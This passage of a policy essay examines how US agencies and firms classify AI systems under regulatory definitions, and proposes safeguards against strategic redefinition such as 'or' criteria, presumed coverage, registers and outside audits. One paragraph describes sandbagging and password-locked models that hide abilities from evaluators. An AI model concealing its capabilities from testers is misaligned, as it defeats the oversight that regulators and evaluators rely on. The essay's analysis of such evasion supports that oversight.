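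An 85% retention rate is fairly reassuring, but the method probably overstates the rate. The 207 matched uses are only 59% of the 351 that agencies flagged in 2024. Any system that changed its name between the two years would have dropped out of the comparison, and at least one such system also lost its label.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) receives hundreds of forms a day about the safety of migrant children it has released to sponsors. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* describes a 2024 entry called "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions", in which AI would recommend which forms to deal with first. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry called "Structuring Notice of Concern Data", which does not mention priorities. The department determined that this system was not high-impact because it only extracts data and checks that forms are complete.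 The new label may be right if the department removed the ranking feature, but if it only stopped mentioning it, this is strategic redefinition. The published explanation is about two sentences long and does not show which of these happened.

None of the four AI uses that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) flagged in 2024 is now labeled high-impact. One of the four is a tool from the software company Palantir that helps officials review information about children separated from their parents. HHS also decided that 13 uses it had presumed to be high-impact were not. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked whether this was "a faithful reading of the definition or an opportunistic reading". HHS did not answer questions from the news site FedScoop.

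Differences in mission explain some of the gap between HHS and Veterans Affairs. Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system and uses AI to help review colonoscopies and breast exams, while HHS mostly pays for care, funds research and regulates. But Brookings counts 89 health and medical uses in the HHS inventory, and neither of the department's two high-impact uses involves diagnosis or treatment. One checks the identity of people offering to care for migrant children, and the other helps verify identity in an eligibility system.

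The compliance deadline of 3 April 2026 led to more changes. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Veterans Affairs retired four deployed systems or moved them back to pre-deployment, so the duties no longer applied to them. Some of these changes look legitimate despite the suspicious timing. A general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision or action, so the Department of Energy probably should not have labelled Copilot high-impact in the first place, and OMB had asked agencies to retire systems that cannot meet the rules.

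### A model form for leaving the category

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies how it would classify software that screens résumés, recommends rejections, or scores or ranks candidates. These tools are presumed high-impact, but OPM says in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that they typically are not if an official reviews the underlying record and uses it to justify the decision. OPM attached a model form that agencies can adapt when they rebut the presumption.

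The conditions are stricter than they first appear. OPM calls the test "functional, not formal", so a use is high-impact if officials merely ratify the software's output, even if the procedure includes a review step. In the earlier recruiting example, the software would be high-impact when used by the recruiter who confirmed each rejection in six seconds, but not when used by the one who read every file.

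These conditions conflict with the reason agencies buy the software. Suppose a vacancy attracts 1,000 applicants and an official needs 15 minutes to read each file. Reading them all takes 250 hours, with or without AI. If the official reads only the 100 files that the software ranks highest, the agency saves 225 hours but rejects 900 people based on a score alone. Under OPM's own test, that use should be high-impact. The agency therefore gets most of the time savings when it is least entitled to the exemption, and it also judges how carefully its own officials read.

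OPM has an interest in the answer. It is adding AI features to the hiring tools it provides to agencies, and its memo opens by warning that agencies may be harming efficiency and quality by failing to adopt AI. However, the memo states that OPM's views are not official OMB determinations and that agencies remain responsible for making their own.

### The case for self-classification

Someone has to review each system, and there are many. If an outside reviewer needed two working days per use, the 3,611 federal uses would take about 33 people a full year, and agencies added around 1,500 uses in 2025. The inventory is also incomplete, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) treats listing every use of off-the-shelf software as impracticable and calls for individual entries only where such a use is high-impact. Private employers and vendors run far more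 systems than the government does.

The people who run a system know things that a reviewer would struggle to learn. For example, whether a score is a principal basis for a decision depends on how officials use it day to day, which technical documents don't record. Companies and agencies can also classify their systems against their own interest. Without an outsider requiring it, Veterans Affairs put 215 of its own uses under the strictest duties.

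A regulator won't necessarily do better. New York City's department reviewed 32 companies and missed nearly all the problems that state auditors found at the same companies. If the city had asked that department to classify every employer's software, the results might have been no more accurate than the employers' own, and employers would have waited longer for them.

The argument from scale is weaker than it appears, however, because nobody needs to review everything. At the same pace, one reviewer would need about a year to check the 110 uses that federal agencies presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out. Those files already exist, since the memo requires a written determination for each. The case for letting agencies classify their own systems is strong, but it gives no reason to leave requests for these determinations to OMB's discretion.

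### Evasion, doubt or neglect

The small number of labels and published audits could mean that companies and agencies are dodging their duties, that most systems are harmless, that the definitions are unclear, or that nobody enforces the rules.

Much of the reason companies and agencies classify so few of their systems as covered is that few meet the definitions. Most of NASA's entries are research projects, and New York's rule exempts any employer that gives software no more weight than an interview. But this does not explain why the comptroller's team found 17 potential breaches at 32 companies, or why a health department with 89 medical uses of AI considers none of them high-impact.

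People with no obligations to avoid also have honest doubts about how to classify AI systems. The appliedAI staff could not classify 40% of their sample. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on Biden's policies, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and that asking whether it is part of the process would be easier. But honest doubt alone should produce errors about equally in both directions, and Brookings found 32 downgrades and eight upgrades. The narrower presumption in Trump's memo would produce some of that imbalance without any bad faith, so the ratio is at most suggestive of deliberate avoidance.

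Officials could also narrow the category by misreading the memo in good faith. The memo refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have several. Brookings paraphrases this as "the" principal basis, and an official who read it that way would exclude any tool that shared influence over a decision with a person.

*Evasion* is consistent with the HHS record, the relabelling around the deadline and the preference for determinations over waivers. The evidence is circumstantial, since no investigator has published a case in which an official knew that a system met the definition and wrote that it did not. It is also hard to reconcile evasion with the retention rate and the large numbers at Veterans Affairs and Justice.

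*Weak enforcement* has the best support, because it appears even where nobody disputes the label. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics found that agencies had left each of the eight safeguard fields blank for about 71% of the 445 uses, and that only 16 uses had an established appeal process. Some of those systems were not yet in service, and a blank field does not prove that an agency skipped the work. Agencies also left gaps before the label existed. After reviewing earlier inventories, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told 15 agencies to add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. This suggests poor record-keeping more than a plan to avoid particular duties.

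These explanations also reinforce each other. When nobody checks, officials who are unsure how to classify a system have little reason to choose the answer that creates more work, and officials who want to avoid the work can claim to be unsure. New York City's own government has the same weakness. A 2026 state audit faulted the city for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city responded that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but that doesn't show how many were missing.

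### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful test of the agencies' classifications would be a second classification by people with nothing to gain. Reviewers would apply the same definition to the facts about each system, without seeing the agency's label. If they agreed with nearly all of the agencies' exclusions, there would be few covered systems. If they disagreed with the agencies and with one another, the definition would be at fault. If they agreed with one another that many excluded systems belonged in the category, honest doubt would be a poor excuse for excluding them.

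The sample should also include the roughly 3,056 systems in the 2025 inventory that agencies did not flag at all, some of which are surprising. HHS, for example, plans to have AI make the "first cut at scoring" essays from applicants for nursing scholarships. It flagged this use as risky in 2024 but did not list it even as presumed high-impact in 2025. If reviewers examined 300 unflagged uses at random and judged 15 to be high-impact, that would suggest agencies had missed roughly 150 in total, more than they openly ruled out.

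An agency could help settle whether software is the "principal basis" for an office's decisions by logging how long officials spend on each case, whether they open the file and how often they depart from the software's advice. Officials who open one file in fifty are just approving the software's output, whatever the written procedure requires. A high rate of agreement alone would prove little, because careful officials will usually agree with accurate software.

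If labels disappear mostly in the weeks before a deadline while the systems stay the same, evasion is a likelier cause than correction. To check this, researchers need a permanent identifier for each system, which some agencies still do not supply, and a dated record of each change to its description.

In New York, the department doesn't know which employers use the software, but vendors do. It could compare a vendor's customer list with the audits those customers have published, then ask the customers that haven't published one how they weight the score. In Europe, the register could provide similar evidence from the end of 2027, if officials publish how many providers rely on each of the four conditions. A large number of "preparatory" hiring tools would be worth investigating, particularly if vendors advertised that the tools would pick the best candidate.

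## How to guard against strategic redefinition

Logs and second opinions can show that a company or agency misapplied a definition. They help less when somebody rewrites the definition or alters a product just enough to fall outside it. Legislators can write laws to guard against both, but they first need a way to tell evasion from honest correction, because a law that blocked every change would let its thresholds go out of date.

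### A test for strategic redefinition

The first thing to check is when a definition was changed. A change made while no system is near the threshold deserves less suspicion than one made days before a product would cross it. Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because a definition's faults often show only when a real system reaches it. For instance, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rule only after Nvidia had designed around it.

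Another safeguard is to check whether a change comes with published reasons and evidence. Someone updating a definition honestly can usually name something learned since the last version, such as a test result, an accident or a fall in price. "The old wording was unclear" is a reason but not evidence, and it would justify a tighter wording as easily as a looser one.

Reviewers can then check who gains from the change. An honest update can benefit a whole industry, as the higher supercomputer limits did in the 1990s, so a gain matters most when whoever benefits also wrote the change.

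The most important question about a new definition is whether it reduced protection when measured risk had not fallen. Reviewers can check this by listing the systems it releases from obligations and seeing whether anything about them has changed. If nobody has measured the risk, that should count against whoever made the change and could have measured it first.

| Change | Timing | Evidence given | Who gained | Protection and risk |
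|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rewrites its chip limits, 2023 | After Nvidia's workaround | The redesigned chip | Not the chip maker | Protection rose |
| California raises SB 53's upper revenue tier, 2025 | Before the law applied to anyone | "Opposition concerns" | Developers earning $100 million to $500 million | Protection fell, with no evidence that risk had |
| Anthropic narrows the insider threats in its security standard, 2025 | Eight days before its first release under the standard | An argument, but no new facts | Anthropic, which wrote the change | Protection fell, with no evidence that risk had |

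Anthropic's change does worst on the test, although the answers do not prove a motive. California's legislators also lightened a duty for reasons unrelated to risk, but they did it in public. A change that looks bad can also pass the test, such as the Energy Department's decision to stop labelling Copilot "high-impact", which was conveniently timed but probably correct.

### Separating the definer from the result

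A company that pays for a duty has a reason to define it narrowly, and an agency may want something from the companies it classifies. One remedy is to split the work between two bodies:

> The agency that sets a threshold under this Act may not decide whether a particular system meets it. Nobody who has a financial interest in a developer, or has worked for one in the past two years, may take part in either task.

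OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a form of outside review when they gave an expert panel the job of verifying any declaration of AGI. The Federation of American Scientists wants outside review for the NSA, which both sets and applies a classified threshold. Its proposal is modeled on FedRAMP, the federal program in which outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies approve them.

Separation achieves little if both bodies answer to the same minister. Separation also shrinks the pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditing, but they estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation. Not all interests are financial. A government that uses software to refuse benefit claims gains from a loose definition of human involvement, and Article 22D lets a British minister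 set that definition.

### Lists that ministers can only lengthen

A legislature can let officials respond to new dangers without letting them abandon old ones:

> The minister may by regulation add a use to Schedule 1. Only an Act of Parliament may remove or narrow one.

A limit on ministers' power to change a list of regulated categories needs to stop them from narrowing a category as well as deleting it. Otherwise, a minister who could not delete "recruitment" might define it to leave out shortlisting. British ministers already work under such a limit when they add to the kinds of sensitive data that get extra protection.

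The limit has to apply to the right list, because ministers who can only add to a list of exemptions can only reduce protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to a power of this kind in Britain's 2025 data bill, which let the minister add "recognised legitimate interests", purposes for which an organisation may use personal data without weighing its own interests against those of the person concerned.

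Harmless entries also pile up, because a legislature rarely finds time to delete them. The method does not suit a compute threshold meant to follow the newest models, since officials would have to raise the threshold to keep up with them.

### "Or" instead of "and"

A company can escape a definition joined by "and" by failing one criterion, as Nvidia did when it slowed a single feature of its chip. If the criteria are joined by "or", the company has to fail all of them:

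> A model is a frontier model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, or if it scores above the published level on the agency's biological or cyber tests.

This wording would cover the distiller if its small model did well on either test. The EU sets a compute threshold but can also designate models below it, and SB 1047 joined its criteria with "or" until legislators replaced the word. Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, any one of which would be enough to trigger obligations, because a model trained on specialised data can be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general tests.

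*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. A second measure helps only if it is hard to aim at both. Yew and colleagues describe two ways a developer can game tests. In "benchmark shopping", it picks tests that make its model look weak, and in "sandbagging", it tunes the model to underperform. Researchers have trained GPT-4 and Claude models to hide an ability until someone enters a password, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions only during inspections. The regulator therefore has to choose the tests and have a way to look for hidden abilities.

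Each "or" also brings in more harmless systems. Drafters tend to respond with exemptions, and every exemption gives companies another way out.

### Presumed coverage and a public register

The company usually holds the facts about its own system, so it makes sense for the company to prove that the system is exempt:

> Software on this list is high-risk until the regulator accepts, in writing, the employer's evidence that it is not.

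A presumption that safety obligations apply should hold until the regulator accepts a rebuttal. The EU's presumption for large models works this way, but American agencies can rebut the presumption that their own AI is high-impact without anyone else's approval.

The weak point is the regulator's staffing, because an exemption that is worth money attracts claims that someone has to review. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the tax authority's estimate that fraud and error in Britain's tax relief for research cost more than £4.1 billion over four years. A tax expert quoted in the press said advisers were cold-calling firms to tell them that their ordinary work counted as research. But slow reviews delay harmless products. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant the easy exemptions quickly.

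A public register lets outsiders do some of the checking:

> An exemption takes effect on the day the public register lists the system's name and use, the exemption claimed, and the facts that support it.

Under this wording, a company that hides its claim has no exemption, which gives it a reason to register. The EU kept a register of exempt high-risk systems after the Commission tried to drop it. Under the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), Illinois will instead publish the names of large frontier developers that file a yearly disclosure statement. As with New York's hiring law, a reader of that list cannot tell whether a missing company is exempt or has ignored the law.

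The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model". The Act doesn't define that phrase, though it defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably read the phrase sensibly, but a company that had failed to file could argue that the penalty didn't apply to it.

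Registers can also fill up with stock phrases. A description precise enough to be useful may reveal to rivals how a product works, so the law needs to let companies put trade secrets in a confidential annex that the regulator can read.

### Reasons before a change, and a default if nobody acts

Illinois, like California, lets large developers justify a material change to their safety frameworks up to 30 days *after* making it. A stricter rule would make the evidence come first:

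> A change that releases any system from a duty takes effect 60 days after the minister publishes the new text, the evidence that risk has fallen, a list of the kinds of system released, and the expert panel's opinion. A change that only adds systems may take effect immediately.

Letting the minister tighten a definition faster than loosen it matters because an ordinary consultation rule slows both changes equally. Even if the minister can ignore the panel's opinion, publishing it shows when the minister has departed from it and gives a court something to compare with the minister's reasons. Consulting the panel can become a formality if the minister picks its members. Where the danger is a cyberattack, the evidence may be secret, but the panel could publish its conclusion without the tests behind it.

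A review date is weak unless something happens when officials miss it. Illinois's emergency management agency must recommend updates to the Act, if it has any, in a yearly report that starts in January 2029, and legislators are free to ignore them. SB 1047's default would have kept companies covered if the agency was late, but it also froze the number. A law meant to track a fixed level of danger could use a default that moves:

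> The agency shall review the compute threshold by 1 January each year. If it publishes no reasoned decision by then, the threshold falls by half.

If the threshold halved each time the agency missed a review, three misses in a row would lower it from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25. Halving is at the cautious end of Anson Ho's estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Companies would then have a reason to want the agency well staffed and punctual, whereas they gain from its delays when the threshold is fixed. An underfunded agency could still let the threshold fall so far that it covered many harmless models. Legislators can also override any default, as the EU's did when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

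### Anti-avoidance rules

Tax authorities have long dealt with transactions that follow every word of a statute but serve only to avoid tax. In 2010 the US Congress wrote the courts' "economic substance" doctrine into the tax code. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction counts only if, apart from the tax saving, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and has a substantial purpose. Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 lets the tax authority cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The authority must first ask an independent panel for its opinion.

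Yew and colleagues call similar conduct in AI "avoision", which means complying with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In one of their examples from older industries, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make plants with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified". In another, a carmaker imported vehicles as passenger cars, which were taxed less, and then tore out the rear seats so that they counted as light trucks, which had looser environmental rules.

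A tax-style rule for AI might be:

> The regulator shall disregard any step that takes a system outside a definition without materially reducing the risk that the definition addresses.

Unlike the tax rules, this wording is based on effects, not motive. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that firms respond to risk categories by reducing their formal exposure or shifting risk to users, and that these responses are rational adaptations to competition. A developer that distils a model to save money is not trying to evade the rules, but its model may be just as dangerous.

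Current laws contain narrower versions of this rule. Illinois counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and the revenue of affiliates. An earlier text from the Illinois General Assembly specified when an outsider who modifies a frontier model becomes a frontier developer, but the enacted text omits that clause. Pistillo and Villalobos's adjustments for distillation and model expansion would close other gaps. Specific rules let companies know whether they are covered, but they stop only the workarounds that drafters already knew about.

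A general rule also covers unfamiliar tricks, but it leaves companies less certain about what the law requires. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that when a law's scope is unclear, some companies do more than they need to and others break the law by accident. Legislators could reduce these problems by letting companies request advance rulings. They could also let the regulator use the general rule only to impose future duties, and reserve fines for breaches of the specific rules.

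### Outside auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The draft Great American AI Act would go further by licensing the auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. The sponsors' summary of the draft, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, and the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison show how the two designs differ.

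| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year from 2028 | Every six months, starting within a year of enactment |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the developer complies with the law's rules on frameworks | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate |
| Who may audit | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Organisations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
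| Who receives the report | The state and the public, both with redactions | The center, and state attorneys general who ask to receive reports |
| Extra checks | None specified | The center can order more audits, for example after an incident |

A compliance audit can expose a company that quietly misreads its own threshold. When OpenAI decided that its framework required certain safeguards only for models with "long-range autonomy", an auditor under the Illinois law would have had to consider whether that was a material deviation and, if so, explain it. But if OpenAI had first rewritten the threshold and published a justification, an auditor checking only for compliance would have had nothing to report. The federal draft would cover that case because its auditors would also judge whether the framework is good enough.

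Neither audit starts until a company accepts that it is a large frontier developer, so a firm that wrongly places itself outside the definition never hires an auditor. An auditor could at least check how a covered company classifies its other products:

> The auditor shall name any model or system that the developer treats as outside a definition in this Act but that the auditor believes falls inside it, and shall give reasons.

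In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, although it is not allowed to make the payment depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors competing for such contracts may start "rubber stamping", as they believe happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list alternatives, including payment by insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by the regulator, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well they work. In the meantime, standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and a public body could inspect the auditors.

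Finding auditors will be difficult. Latham & Watkins note that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. Two leading evaluators are small. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. Developers in Illinois may also restrict auditors' note-taking and make them work on site, which protects secrets but slows thorough audits.

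Under the federal draft, auditors could lose their licences for failing to stay independent or for using obsolete methods. But the draft also makes them immune from claims over losses caused by models they have audited. Without some protection, few organisations would risk signing off on a model that might cause a billion dollars in damage. Full immunity is more protection than they need, because it also covers auditors who never reviewed the files.

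Congress may not settle these details soon. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced a stand-alone FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger draft. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the bill keeps the independent audits and bases duties on a developer's size. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

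### Letting affected people sue

A company that a new definition covers can usually go to court, as the makers of small electric motors did long before *Loper Bright*. People who lose protection when a definition narrows often cannot. In Illinois only the attorney general may enforce SB 315, which expressly gives private citizens no right to sue. A broader rule might be:

> Any person assessed by a system, or an organisation acting for such people, may ask a court to decide whether the system falls under this Act or whether a change to a definition was lawful.

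The SCHUFA case on credit scores shows that one borrower can widen a definition for everyone, though slowly. Many people in the same position don't know they were assessed by software, so the right to sue helps them only if companies must disclose their systems.

The right to sue is also less useful for frontier models, because their worst dangers threaten everyone and US federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury. Companies will object that lawsuits expose secrets and invite nuisance claims. Limiting the court to a declaration, with no damages, would address much of the concern about nuisance claims.

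### What the safeguards cost together

Bommasani and colleagues argue that obligations should be proportionate to risk and that organisations should have the resources to meet them. Joining criteria with "or", presuming coverage and using lists that only grow all work against these aims by widening coverage. Brundage and colleagues describe a choice between false positives, where harmless systems face heavy duties, and false negatives, where dangerous systems face light ones. They warn that start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might never launch their products.

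Delay can also burden companies unnecessarily. Suppose a change that loosens a definition needs three months for an expert opinion and two for notice. The compute behind leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to follow them would be too low by a factor of about two when the change took effect. Companies that should have been exempt would have spent five months complying.

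It is therefore better to choose safeguards against the most likely form of evasion than to use all ten. The burden of proof matters most when the company holds the facts. If a minister has the power to change the definition, a legislature should focus more on requiring published reasons and lists that can be added to but not shortened.

### Redrafting the hiring law

The invented hiring law required a yearly test of software only if it scored, ranked or rejected applicants, handled more than 10,000 applications a year, and had a significant effect on who got the job. It exempted software whose rejections a person reviewed, and it covered nothing until a standards body published its method.

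A new version might use "or", a presumption, a register and an anti-avoidance rule:

> 1. Hiring software is high-risk if it scores, ranks or rejects more than 10,000 applicants a year, or if it has a significant effect on who gets a job.
> 2. Software that meets the first condition stays high-risk until the regulator accepts the employer's proof that it has no significant effect on who gets a job.
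> 3. An exemption starts when the public register shows the employer's proof and the regulator's reasons.
> 4. The regulator shall disregard any human step, division of work or change of label that leaves applicants at the same risk.

The automatic exemption for human review is gone, although an employer can still use careful review as part of its proof. The clause about the standards body stays because none of the four safeguards deals with it. Suppose the supermarket chain, which receives 40,000 applications a year, tries to avoid the test.

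| What the chain does | Old law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Runs four copies of the software, each handling exactly 10,000 applications | Escapes | Fails, because the regulator adds them together |
| Has a manager approve the whole list with one click | Escapes if a click counts as review | Fails, because the click leaves the risk unchanged |
| Uses software to choose who sees the job advert | Escapes | Probably covered by the second condition |
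| Decides privately that the tool is only a filing aid, and registers nothing | Escapes unless someone checks | Escapes unless someone checks |
| Persuades the regulator to narrow "significant effect" in its guidance | Escapes | Escapes |
| Benefits when the standards body misses its deadline | Escapes | Escapes |

The new clause stops the moves that involve rearranging software or staff. It does little about employers that say nothing, because a register lists only the employers that claim an exemption. The regulator could find these employers by comparing the vendor's customer list with the tests on file, or rejected applicants could sue if employers had to tell them about the software.

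The last two moves succeed because they target whoever interprets the law or determines when its obligations begin. Legislators could require evidence and an expert opinion before guidance narrows a term. They could also replace the clause about the standards body with a default that lets laboratories use any reasonable published method until the official one appears. The chain's best remaining options would then be to hide the software, lobby the legislature or pay for the test.

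The new clause imposes costs on small employers. It now covers a bakery that hires two people a year with an online scoring tool, because the tool has a significant effect on who gets the job. If the bakery bought a standard product, the vendor could have it tested once for all its customers, but a small firm that wrote its own tool would have to pay for the whole test. Legislators might exempt employers that receive fewer than 100 applications a year. A supermarket chain with 500 shops could then have each shop do its own hiring, with 80 applications each, and the regulator would need the fourth rule to count those applications together.
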